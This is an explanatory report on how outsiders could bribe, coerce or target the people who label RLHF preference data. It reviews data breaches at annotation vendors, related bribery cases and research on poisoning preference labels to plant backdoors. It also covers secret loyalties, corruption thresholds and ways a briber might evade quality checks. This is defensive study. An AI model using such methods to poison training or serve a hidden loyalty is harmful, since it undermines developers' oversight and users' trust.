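# Protecting the people who label AI preference data from bribery, coercion and targeting

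## How preference data is collected and where an outsider could apply pressure

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called annotators, to compare two answers to the same question and say which is better. The records of these choices are called preference data. The companies then train their models to give more answers of the kind annotators chose, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Before this, in pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. The stages after pre-training, including RLHF, are called post-training, and they turn the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests.

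By 2023, developers had used reinforcement learning from human feedback on OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses. Because the feedback comes from people, an outsider who wants a model to behave differently can find some of them and pay or threaten them, without hacking anything.

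### From a prompt to a trained model

Collection starts with a prompt like one a user might type. The model produces two answers and an annotator picks one. In some projects the annotator also writes the prompt. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces an early Anthropic interface in which the worker chats with the model and chooses between two replies. Anthropic recorded how strongly the worker preferred one reply on an eight-point scale, but used only the choice itself for training.

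The chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, and sometimes both are wrong. Lambert also shows a pair of ChatGPT answers with almost identical contents, and a dishonest choice between two such answers looks the same as an honest one.

Next the developer trains a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. The usual recipe, as Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) give it in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons:

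P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and only the gap between them matters. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the probability is 0.73, so about 73 of 100 annotators should pick A. Training runs this in reverse: it starts from the choices and adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit, by minimising the average of −log P over the choices that annotators made. Suppose that ten of the 73 switch to B for money. The split becomes 63 to 37, the best-fitting gap drops from about 1 to about 0.53, and the reward model has lost nearly half of its preference for A. (The hundred annotators are a convenience. In practice a reward model generalises from many different pairs, each with perhaps one judgment or a few.)

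In the last step, the language model writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to maximise the average score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Annotators need not see any of these answers, and the reward model applies what it learned from their choices to prompts that none of them saw. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the annotators' choices, making the chosen answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

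Developers buy comparisons in bursts, because comparisons work best when the answers come from a recent version of the model in training. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The developer uses the early batches to settle the instructions and discards more of their data for poor quality than it does with later batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the team hopes to see the model improve. An annotator is therefore worth bribing only while the right project is running, and a bribe in the first week may buy labels that the developer discards.

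### Who stands between developer and annotator

Annotators rarely work for the company whose model they judge. Keri Lloyd of Article One Advisors, a human-rights consultancy, told Thomson Reuters that some are in-house employees, some work for outsourcing firms, and many are independent contractors who bid for tasks on online platforms and are paid per task.

The fullest 2026 figures on this supply chain come from Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, published in March by SOMO, a Dutch centre for research on multinational corporations. Silva cites a business database of almost 500 companies that collect and label AI data, and traces at least 30 intermediaries to five buyers: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Amazon appears to use 18 of the 30, and Google and Microsoft appear to use 15 each. Twenty are headquartered in the United States,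 though many such firms recruit worldwide. Amazon advertises access to more than 500,000 contractors through Mechanical Turk, its crowdwork platform. Arends (2026), in *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, quotes a forecast that the market will grow from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $10.2 billion in 2034.

These numbers cover all kinds of data work, including labelling for self-driving cars. Silva relied on public sources, so the list of 30 is probably incomplete. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the five buyers. There is no separate figure for the people who compare chatbot answers, or for those who do so for one particular model. An attacker would need to find that last group, which could be small.

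An outsider trying to reach annotators could learn something from what developers and vendors disclose. Developers have published a little about their annotators. OpenAI, for example, reported that roughly half of its evaluators on one project were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. Developers are more guarded about vendors, the companies that recruit and manage annotators for them. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta all refused to disclose which annotation services they used. Vendors disclose more because they want to impress investors and customers. At one point Google accounted for about 30 per cent of the revenue of Appen, a large vendor. Amazon's cloud marketplace recommends other vendors by name. However, according to Lambert, some vendors have named customers they never worked for, so a client list can mislead.

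Arends describes contracts below the vendor level that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens. Each extra firm makes the client harder to identify, but it may also hold another list of workers' names.

Platforms recruit the lowest tier of workers openly. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) found that platforms advertised projects on their own websites and on LinkedIn, commonly under a nickname and with no client named. Workers often had to sign non-disclosure agreements. Dias, a reporter, got around the secrecy by contacting workers directly and joining the groups where they help each other with tasks. Someone with bad intentions could use the same method.

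The vendor, and sometimes the client, holds the most detailed records. A worker at the Nairobi office of Sama, an outsourcing firm, told Arends that she checked in by biometric scan and that Meta's software then tracked her productivity until the end of the shift. Anyone who stole such records could learn who was working on what, and vendors such as Mercor have been breached.

Hiding the client's name from annotators gives limited protection against bribery, because a briber who cares about a subject does not need to know which model an annotator is judging. He can give annotators a rule that works on any project, such as choosing the answer more favorable to his company whenever it comes up.

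### Bribery, coercion and targeting

Bribery means that an outsider pays an annotator to give judgments other than the annotator's own. Coercion means that the outsider gets such judgments by threatening the annotator's safety, reputation, immigration status or income. Targeting comes before either, when the outsider finds out who the annotators are, or who labels a given subject, in order to approach them.

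Many things besides outside pressure spoil preference data. Casper and colleagues point out that annotators paid per example have an incentive to cut corners. Dias found that some Brazilian workers checking posts for Meta under time pressure asked ChatGPT to classify them. This is carelessness, and nobody outside the project chooses which way the resulting errors lean. Annotators also disagree honestly because they differ in background and values, and someone who sincerely reports a minority view is doing the job. Finally, an annotator with a cause or a grudge may attack the model without anyone paying them to do it.

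An outside buyer differs from all of these in that he can give many people the same instruction. Careless errors tend to scatter and partly cancel, although Casper and colleagues warn that they can also lean the same way, for example when the instructions lead annotators to favour evasive answers. A lone attacker controls only his own labels, while a briber controls as many as he can buy. But the briber has to find willing people, trust them not to report him, and check that they did what he paid for. Someone who uses coercion also has to check the work, and his victim might go to the developer if it were safe to do so. A bribed annotator has more reason to keep quiet because he has taken the money.

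### Who would want to, and how the worry took shape

In *AI Integrity*, a report on secret tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider states the most likely attackers. States have the budgets and the strategic motive, and they have sabotaged industrial systems before. Banerjee and Aarne rank insiders and terrorist groups next, and they rank criminals low because ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort. They describe a profitable scheme in which someone biases a model in favour of certain securities and buys those securities before the advice spreads, but they think the obstacles are too great.

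Their ranking rests partly on how much technical skill an attack requires, and paying someone to click on the left-hand answer requires very little. A company that wants its products recommended, or a public figure who wants to be described favourably, may therefore be a more likely threat than the ranking implies, at least if they want only modest favours. This argument considers only the skill required, and leaves open whether enough annotators would accept payment.

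Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, tested seven pairs of openly available models and traced geopolitical bias to post-training, the stage at which annotators work, rather than to the pre-training text, as is commonly assumed. This suggests that a government seeking to bias a model might target this stage. Post-training includes a good deal besides human comparisons, however, so the result does not show that annotators cause the bias. Banerjee and Aarne add that testers can detect a broad political bias fairly easily by repeatedly putting sensitive questions to the model. A narrow bias on an obscure subject would be harder to find, since testers would have to think of the subject first.

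In an early discussion of this risk, Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that RLHF needs many evaluators, so "the possibility of some being compromised is a concern". They gave it one paragraph and did not specify who might compromise the evaluators. Their example is an annotator who can talk to the model about anything and always prefers the harmful answer when a certain phrase appears. This would plant a backdoor, harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a prompt contains the phrase. They said it was unclear how feasible such attacks are and classed the problem as "tractable", meaning that better methods could address it without abandoning RLHF.

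Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, from 2025, argued that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power with the help of advanced AI systems loyal only to them. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes deliberately inserting a secret loyalty into a model as one route to such a coup. The 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. A summary of that paper, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, lists states, corporations and AI company executives among the possible beneficiaries. It also describes a similar real case from July 2025, when users found xAI's model Grok 4 consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions.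 xAI said it had not intended this, and nothing in the case involves annotators.

In this literature, human feedback is one of several routes of attack. Banerjee and Aarne name RLHF datasets as a target and suspect that developers vet post-training data less strictly than text from the open web. They say an attacker needs insider access because most of this data is private. They make an exception for feedback from ordinary users, since an attacker could pose as a user, coax bad answers out of a model and give those answers a thumbs-up.

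Annotators share traits with both outsiders and insiders. They work outside the developer's organization, usually for another employer, but they add data directly to the dataset. An attacker who bribes an annotator can therefore insert data as an insider could, but doesn't gain the knowledge of the developer's filters that makes an employee so dangerous.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) treats company leaders and state actors, rather than annotators, as the main suspects. It argues that they would direct automated AI researchers to do the work, since training a model to scheme for someone and resist correction is probably too hard for one person unaided. If so, bribing annotators is a poor way to create the most dangerous kind of loyalty, though it could still produce a bias on one topic or a simple backdoor. The essay also notes that a loyalty survives best when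 it is introduced near the end of training, because less training remains to erase it. This favours bribing annotators, since preference training comes late, although developers now keep updating models after release.

### What a bribe corrupts

The damage also depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may hold a kind of authority, as a representative sample of the public that decides how the system should behave. Coyne drew the distinction to guide the design of training pipelines, but it also applies to bribery.

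When annotators are hired to judge responses as the designers would, a bribed annotator is failing to do that job. The designers know what they wanted, so they lose nothing by overruling the annotator's labels. They can also catch a bribed annotator with gold questions, which are items whose answers they have fixed in advance and mixed in unannounced. OpenAI's early practice seems to have worked this way, since it selected annotators partly for agreement with its researchers.

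When annotators supply evidence, someone who bribes them is paying for false evidence. Taking the majority view of several annotators is a sound way to settle a factual question if each is right more often than wrong and their errors are independent. If someone pays three of five annotators to give the same answer, their errors are no longer independent, and the majority view is the briber's opinion, even though it looks like real agreement. If the question was what the community thinks, the result misrepresents the community's opinion.

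Under the authority account, a bribed annotator is most like a bought legislator, and Coyne describes such a group of annotators as a "mini-legislature". The briber takes a share in a decision that belonged to the public. The bribery is also hard to detect, because there is no correct answer apart from the vote for a gold question to test against, and Coyne notes that representatives of a divided population should not be expected to agree. This account of the annotator's role is often most plausible for the subjects on which outsiders would most like to buy influence, such as politics and reputations.

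### How much still rests on human comparisons

Developers have been replacing some human judgments with cheaper ones. In AI feedback, another model compares the answers. A program can also choose between answers when the task has a checkable result. In mathematics, the correct solution becomes the chosen answer and an incorrect one the rejected answer. Software can likewise check whether a poem meets a prompt's requirement that every sentence start with the letter g. Lambert expects AI feedback to take over a larger share of the work, and reports that many teams new to RLHF use no human data. Developers also now buy prompts and very difficult tasks from people, as well as preference judgments.

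Lambert still says the datasets behind the most popular models come from professional workforces. But the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown, and as of 2026 no developer has released an open model with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

The substitution is also uneven. Automatic checks work where answers are right or wrong, as in algebra, but a briber is unlikely to care much about those answers. A human or an AI judge still has to decide whether an answer treats a government fairly or a company too kindly. An AI judge's standards come from whoever trained and instructed it, and a team that downloads a ready-made reward model inherits the choices of annotators it never hired. A developer that cuts its human annotators from a thousand to fifty has fewer people to protect, but if it uses their judgments to train or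 check the AI judges, a briber gains more influence from each annotator.

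## Recorded leaks, bribes and threats against outsourced workers

As of October 2026, there is no publicly known case of an outsider bribing or threatening an annotator to change preference labels. Hackers have stolen records about annotators from one vendor, and another vendor left such records where anyone with a link could read them. But outsiders have bribed or threatened people in similar jobs, mostly customer-support agents and the content moderators who decide which posts a social network removes.

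In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued a former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), accusing him of tampering with code to damage an AI training project. But he worked inside the company, and the accusation concerned code rather than labels and did not involve an outside payer.

### Why a case might go unseen

Several of the incidents below became public because the criminals made themselves known. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, received an email demanding $20 million. The hackers who claimed to have Mercor's data posted samples of it. Someone who bribes workers to change preference labels has a reason to stay hidden, because the developer would discard the labels if it found out. This kind of bribery is also harder to notice than paying a worker to delete a post, because nothing goes missing.

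A vendor that noticed strange labels would have more ordinary explanations than bribery. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes secret WhatsApp groups where workers learn to have an AI model do the task, hide their location behind a proxy server, and keep several accounts in case the vendor suspends one. The vendor might mistake a bribed annotator for another worker breaking these rules and close the account without asking whether anyone had paid for the answers.

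Vendors also have little obligation to disclose incidents to the public. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected workers, is on file with the state of Massachusetts because breach laws make companies report stolen personal information. Those laws don't require a vendor to report that an annotator took money to pick the wrong answer. Even when a government investigates, the facts can take years to emerge. Saudi officials cultivated Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015, and US prosecutors brought charges in 2019, so a bribe from 2023 might still be secret if it took as long to surface.

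However, annotators do talk to reporters. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) described hundreds of contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's answers to real users' prompts. Cox had seen their instruction guides, Slack channels, rating system and some of the prompts. His article also invited people who review prompts for OpenAI or Anthropic to contact him by encrypted message. If bribe offers were common, somebody would probably have told a journalist about one. The lack of such reports is some evidence against widespread bribery, but little evidence against a handful of careful approaches.

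### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 hackers broke into Mercor and copied some of its experts' personal information. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data, and says it has nearly five million experts. Its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google.

The hackers reached Mercor through software that much of the industry also used. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) traces the attack to a group called TeamPCP. The group first compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws, and through it obtained the login credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services. It used those credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on the main public repository for Python software. One version ran its malware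 when a program loaded the library, and the other ran it every time Python started. Both collected passwords and access keys and sent them to a server the attackers controlled.

The poisoned versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes, according to The Next Web. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, says developers removed the code within hours. That was long enough for the code to spread, since programmers download LiteLLM millions of times a day. The Next Web dates the release to 27 March, but Mercor's letter says the intruder had access to its systems from 24 to 30 March, so the release probably came earlier.

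Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" that the attack affected. TeamPCP spread malware widely, and nothing suggests that it was looking for annotators, but Mercor kept files on them. A vendor can therefore lose its workers' details to attackers who have no interest in AI training but may sell them to someone who does.

The breach became public when Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have Mercor's data. Mercor confirmed the intrusion at the end of March, and the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks cyberattacks, called Mercor the first organisation to acknowledge being a victim of the campaign. How Lapsus$ got the data is unclear, though security researchers think it was working with TeamPCP. The samples Lapsus$ posted appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. According to The Next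 Web, the gang then began auctioning the data on criminal forums.

Lapsus$ claimed about four terabytes. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by a law firm suing Mercor, gives a breakdown that the plaintiffs took from public reports:

- about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, such as résumés, verified contact details and Social Security numbers
- about 3 terabytes of video and identity checks, including interview recordings and government identity documents
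- about 939 gigabytes of source code and data from internal systems.

These figures add up to the claimed total, but they seem to come from the hackers, who profit from exaggerating what they have for sale.

Mercor has confirmed less. In its letter, it says that an intruder downloaded data from its systems, including recipients' personal information. The copy on file is a template, with a blank where each recipient's letter would list the kinds of data taken. In a public statement of 25 June, Mercor (2026) said that the breach affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its experts, that it had no evidence of fraudulent use, and that no employee data was affected. It did not give the number of experts or the volume of data.

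The first lawsuit, filed on 1 April, alleges that more than 40,000 people were exposed. That is less than one per cent of five million, so the lawsuit and Mercor's statement could both be right. But 40,000 people would still be a long list for an attacker, and he couldn't tell from the percentage whether the annotators he wants are on it.

By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven proposed class actions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the hackers took recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Those in the case that Hausfeld brought allege that the hackers also took background checks and tax and banking information, and that the screenshots came from monitoring software that Mercor used. They also allege that Mercor scored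 workers and showed clients the resulting profiles. Mercor told the *Journal* that it strongly disputes "the speculative claims in these lawsuits". No court had established these allegations when the lawyers and reporters described them.

If the allegations are right, the stolen files would be very useful for bribery or coercion. An attacker who wanted a chatbot to speak well of a drug could use the résumés to find doctors who do this work, and the verified contact details to write to them. Screenshots might show which project a doctor was on, and a background check might reveal something to threaten them with. In its letter, Mercor offered workers two years of credit monitoring and advised them to watch their bank statements and credit reports, but didn't advise them on what to do if a stranger offers money for particular answers.

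ARI's *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025) notes that annotation companies also sell the software that collects people's scores of model answers. An intruder with access to that software might be able to change the scores directly, without involving the workers. No account of the Mercor breach describes such tampering, and many of Mercor's customers run the work on their own platforms, which Mercor says kept the effect on customer information small.

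The clients seem to have worried mostly about their own secrets. Because Mercor worked for several competing laboratories, the hackers may have obtained details of how each selects data and instructs annotators. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, and Anthropic had not commented publicly on its exposure by early April. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta later ended the relationship after a security review. This seems inconsistent with Mercor's statement in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, unless Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab.

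A briber who knows the developer's instructions for judging answers can also give a bribed annotator a justification that fits them. If the instructions reveal how the developer checks the work, the briber can tell the annotator when to label honestly.

### Scale AI's public documents

Scale AI, another large vendor, exposed its contractors' details without being hacked. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that the company ran much of its work through Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The reporters found 85 documents with sensitive project details, including work for Google, Meta and xAI. One xAI project had 700 prompts for improving the model's conversation.

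Some of the leaked Scale AI files covered thousands of contract annotators, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Spreadsheets listed personal Gmail addresses next to labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks", and others recorded pay disputes or named contractors whom Scale had banned by mistake. GuruFocus' *Scale AI Faces Security Concerns Over Use of Public Google Docs* reports that Scale opened an investigation and turned off public sharing. Google and xAI declined to comment, and Meta did not respond. There was no evidence that anyone had exploited the files.

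The records stolen from Mercor, as the plaintiffs describe them, are mostly the kind that identity thieves want. Scale's spreadsheets held less about each person, but they would help a briber choose whom to approach. A contractor with a "high quality" rating and an unresolved pay dispute would be a better choice than one marked as cheating, whom Scale was already trying to remove (another file was called "move all cheating taskers"). Scale trusts the highly rated contractor's labels, and the dispute gives him a reason to resent the company. The spreadsheets also listed contractors' personal email addresses, so Scale would not see an offer sent there.

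An outsider would first have had to get a link. This was probably not difficult, because thousands of contractors worked on the projects and any of them could have forwarded one without taking anything or breaking into any system.

### Bribed support agents at Coinbase

The Coinbase case shows that criminals can bribe several outsourced workers at one company. In a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in May 2025, Coinbase said that someone had paid several contractors or employees in support jobs outside the United States to copy customer information from internal systems they could already access for their work. They took names, addresses, phone numbers, images of identity documents and account balances, which the criminals used to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into sending money. Coinbase told the attorney general of Maine that the theft began in December 2024 and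 affected 69,461 people.

The filing does not explain how the criminals found the agents. Reuters reported in June 2025 that at least part of the theft happened at an office in Indore, India, run by the American outsourcing company TaskUs. Former employees said that colleagues had caught a woman there photographing her work screen with her own phone, and that TaskUs dismissed more than 200 people soon after. Plaintiffs suing TaskUs later alleged that the criminals paid $200 per photograph.

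Coinbase's monitoring had caught some agents opening customer records without a business reason, and the company dismissed them. It learned the extent of the scheme on 11 May, when the extortion email arrived. Coinbase refused to pay the $20 million demanded and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest. It estimated its costs at $180 million to $400 million.

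Of the recorded cases, this one involves the workers most similar to annotators. Like many annotators, the agents worked in a low-wage country for an outsourcing company, serving a rich client abroad. TaskUs sells data labelling as well as customer support. There is little reason to think that data labellers are more honest than support agents, or would be less tempted by $200.

But the criminals in this case could inspect what they bought. A photograph of a customer's account shows at once whether it is worth $200, and a buyer who gets a blurred or useless one can stop paying. Preference labels are harder to buy because the buyer usually has only the annotator's word for how they voted. The buyer also sees no benefit until the developer trains and releases a model, and by then can't tell which annotators did what they were paid to do.

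A bribed annotator is, however, harder to detect than the agents were. The agents revealed themselves by opening records that were not part of their work, whereas a bribed annotator opens only his assigned tasks and clicks one of the two answers, as he normally would.

### Saudi Arabia's agents at Twitter, and bribes at Amazon

The Twitter case involved a government paying for private user data, though the two men involved were employees rather than outsourced workers. One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East, so he could meet a Saudi official as part of his normal work. Prosecutors said the official gave him a luxury watch in London in December 2014. Abouammo then looked up private details behind accounts that criticised the Saudi government, and $200,000 went to a bank account in Lebanon in a relative's name. A jury in San Francisco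 convicted him in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other charges.

Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, was a Twitter engineer with access to user data. According to the criminal complaint, an intermediary who ran a social-media marketing company put him in touch with the same official, and they met in Washington in May 2015. Over the next six months he viewed the private data of more than 6,000 accounts. Prosecutors cited notes suggesting that he hoped for a secure position in Saudi Arabia. The *New York Times* reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter about him in late 2015. He flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him, and he has not stood trial.

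This case shows that a state can be motivated enough to go to considerable trouble to corrupt two people at a technology company. Saudi Arabia approached them through work contacts and ties to their home country. Annotators have such ties too, and vendors seek out speakers of particular languages, so a state would know where to look for recruits. But Saudi Arabia paid for access that few people at Twitter had, and it could read the phone numbers and email addresses as soon as they arrived. An annotator has no such access, and a state would need to recruit enough annotators to shift a model. If it had to spend as much time and money on each as Saudi Arabia spent on Abouammo, it would probably look for another way to influence the model.

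Bribes have bought decisions as well as data. In September 2020 the US Department of Justice announced the indictment of six people for paying more than $100,000 in bribes to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors. Prosecutors said the workers reinstated products and sellers that Amazon had suspended, and helped to attack rival sellers' listings. One of the accused had taken bribes as a seller-support worker in Hyderabad, India, and later recruited former colleagues. This is closer to bribing an annotator, because the worker misuses his judgment rather than copying a file, and because the buyers were merchants who wanted better sales. An annotator who has left a project could recruit former colleagues in the same way. The merchants, however, could check that a bribe had worked by seeing whether the product was back on sale.

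### Facebook moderators and suspected extremists

Facebook identified its moderators to people they had banned, Solon reported in *Revealed: Facebook exposed identities of moderators to suspected terrorists* (*Guardian*, June 2017). At the time, moderators logged in to work with their personal Facebook profiles. In 2016, a software fault made a moderator's profile appear in a group's activity log whenever the moderator removed one of the group's administrators, and the remaining administrators could see it.

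The fault affected more than 1,000 workers in 22 departments. About 40 of them worked in a counter-terrorism unit in Dublin. Facebook put six people in its highest risk category after concluding that potential terrorists had probably viewed their profiles. Moderators discovered the problem when they began receiving friend requests from people connected with groups they were investigating.

One of the six was an Iraqi-born Irish citizen in his early twenties who earned about €13 an hour at an outsourcing firm. He learned that seven people associated with a group he had banned had looked at his profile, and fled to eastern Europe, where he hid for five months. Facebook offered the six home alarms and transport to work. It said that probably only a small fraction of the exposed names had been viewed and that it had no evidence of any threat to the workers or their families.

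This was a case of targeting. Facebook's software gave the extremists the name of the moderator who had ruled against them, so they didn't have to search for it. Nobody is known to have demanded anything from these moderators, and no decision is known to have changed. Annotators are safer from this kind of exposure, since a user who dislikes a chatbot's answer has no log identifying the annotator who preferred it. But that protection depends on how the developer stores its records, and the Facebook moderators had no way of knowing about the fault until the friend requests came.

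Exposure alone also harmed the worker who fled, and he lost the income from his job while hiding. An annotator who thinks a violent group can find him might start choosing answers the group would like before it has asked for anything. A developer would have trouble telling those choices apart from honest preferences.

### Threats to moderators of Ethiopian content in Kenya

Moderators in Kenya say that an armed group did make a demand. They worked in Nairobi, reviewing Facebook posts from Ethiopia for Sama, the outsourcing company that also employed the worker whose biometric check-ins Arends described. In December 2024, Reuters reported on sworn statements that some of them had filed in a lawsuit by 185 moderators against Meta and its contractors over the loss of their jobs.

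One moderator said that the Oromo Liberation Army, a rebel group in Ethiopia, had told them to stop removing its posts or face "dire consequences". Another said that the group had sent him a message listing his and his colleagues' names and addresses, and that he was now afraid to visit his family in Ethiopia. It is not clear from the reported statements how the group got the names. The moderators said that Sama at first dismissed their complaints and accused them of inventing the threats, though it later investigated and moved one moderator to a safe house.

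These statements are evidence from one side of a lawsuit. Meta and Sama did not comment to Reuters, and the group did not respond. There is no report that anyone left a post up because of the threats. But a list of names and addresses is specific, and Sama's decision to use a safe house suggests that it came to take at least one threat seriously.

This is the recorded case closest to coercion of an annotator. The job required people who spoke the language, so the workers had personal ties to the conflict whose content they judged, and the group could use those ties to frighten them. A developer that needs annotators who speak Oromo or Amharic, or who understand a particular government's propaganda, will often hire people whose relatives are within reach of the group or government involved. Such annotators are also few, so an attacker has fewer people to find.

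The rebels could see whether their posts stayed up, and could have repeated the threat the next day if the posts came down. Someone threatening annotators would have no such way to check whether they had obeyed. A worker who knew this could ignore the demand and claim to have complied, but he would be putting his family at risk if the attacker knew enough about the project to catch the lie. He would also need his employer to believe that he had been threatened. If the moderators' account is right, Sama at first treated the threats as made up, and an annotator who expected that response would have good reason to comply and say nothing.

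## How many labels, and how many people, an attacker would need

An outsider who wants to change a model through its annotators has to bribe or threaten enough of them to corrupt a certain share of the labels. Researchers have estimated this share by reversing some of the choices in existing preference datasets and training models on the altered data. They have usually had to reverse between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the choices to plant a backdoor or a narrow bias, and far more to change a model's general behaviour. Five per cent of the labels could come from two people or from a hundred, depending on how the developer divides the work.

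### The 2023 baseline

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested a backdoor like the one Casper and colleagues had described. A dishonest annotator adds a secret trigger to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better, hoping the trained model will comply with any harmful request that includes the trigger.

For data, Rando and Tramèr used about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make its models less harmful. In that project the same person wrote the prompt and chose between the answers, so one bribed annotator could have done everything the attack requires. (A developer can give the two jobs to different people.)

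Rando and Tramèr first trained reward models based on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, using versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). With clean data, the reward models gave the safer answer a higher score about 75 per cent of the time. After 0.5 per cent of the comparisons, or 212 of them, were corrupted, that figure fell to 44 per cent on prompts containing the trigger. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the reward models were now scoring the harmful answer higher more often than not on those prompts. With 4 per cent corrupted, the figure was about 30 per cent, and corrupting more made little difference.

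The reward models' accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at about 75 per cent even when a tenth of the data was corrupt, so a developer who tested them in the usual way would not have noticed the corruption.

But users talk only to the chatbot that the reward model helps train. When Rando and Tramèr trained chatbots with the corrupted reward models, the backdoor appeared only once 5 per cent of the comparisons, about 2,130 labels, were corrupt. It was stronger at 10 per cent. In one example, the prompt asks whether to run over a person who is blocking the car. With the trigger added, the larger model evaded the question at 4 per cent and answered yes at 5 per cent. The backdoor appeared at about the same corruption rate in the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models.

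Rando and Tramèr concluded that corrupting 5 per cent of the labels was probably impractical for a real attacker. Whether this is impractical depends on how many people produce the labels, which they did not examine.

### Why the second stage is harder

A dishonest annotator controls the labels on answers already in the dataset, but he can't choose or label the new answers the chatbot writes in the second stage, reinforcement learning.

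The reward model also can't reinforce answers the chatbot never writes. A chatbot that has learned to refuse harmful requests will rarely write a harmful answer, so a corrupted reward model has few chances to give one a high score. Corrupting more comparisons helps the attacker because the reward model then favours harmful answers by a wider margin and more of the prompts in the second stage contain the trigger.

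The trigger reaches the second stage, reinforcement learning, only if the developer reuses the annotators' prompts there. Rando and Tramèr assumed this reuse because Anthropic had described it. If a developer uses other prompts, the trigger may never appear at that stage, and the attack would probably need more corrupted labels or fail.

Rando and Tramèr also suspect that the method tolerates some bad labels because it has to cope with honest disagreement. Annotators often disagree about which answer is less harmful, so a training method that failed because of a few conflicting labels would not work on ordinary data.

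The threshold can be lower than 5 per cent. When Rando and Tramèr went through the prompts twice in the second stage, 3 per cent was enough. The backdoor was weaker than after a single pass at 5 per cent, even though the chatbot had seen more corrupted prompts in total, which suggests that the share of corrupt labels matters more than the raw number. An attack limited to prompts about murder also worked at 3 per cent, but the backdoor was much less effective on other subjects.

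An attacker who can only corrupt comparisons may need to corrupt more than 5 per cent of them. Before reinforcement learning, developers usually put a model through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate sample answers. Rando and Tramèr included their corrupted examples in this stage too, for simplicity, and reported that the attack also works when this stage is left clean. But in 2026 Sanderson and colleagues corrupted each stage separately on newer open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, with up to 8 billion parameters, and found that corrupting 5 per cent of the comparisons alone had almost no effect on the finished chatbot.

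When Sanderson and colleagues also corrupted 2 per cent of the sample refusals used in fine-tuning (about 90 of 4,500), the backdoor survived in all their models except the smallest, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Corrupting the sample refusals alone also failed, because clean preference training suppressed the backdoor. The combination probably works because fine-tuning teaches the model to write harmful answers after the trigger, and the corrupted reward model can then reward those answers.

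If this result holds more widely, a briber who wants a backdoor in a model trained by reinforcement learning needs help from people who write sample answers as well as people who compare answers. An annotator who only compares answers would then be less dangerous than the 2023 result implies. At some vendors, the same people may do both jobs.

### When the developer trains directly on the choices

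Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes much of this protection. It uses no reward model, and the chatbot learns from the answer the annotator chose even if it would not have written that answer itself.

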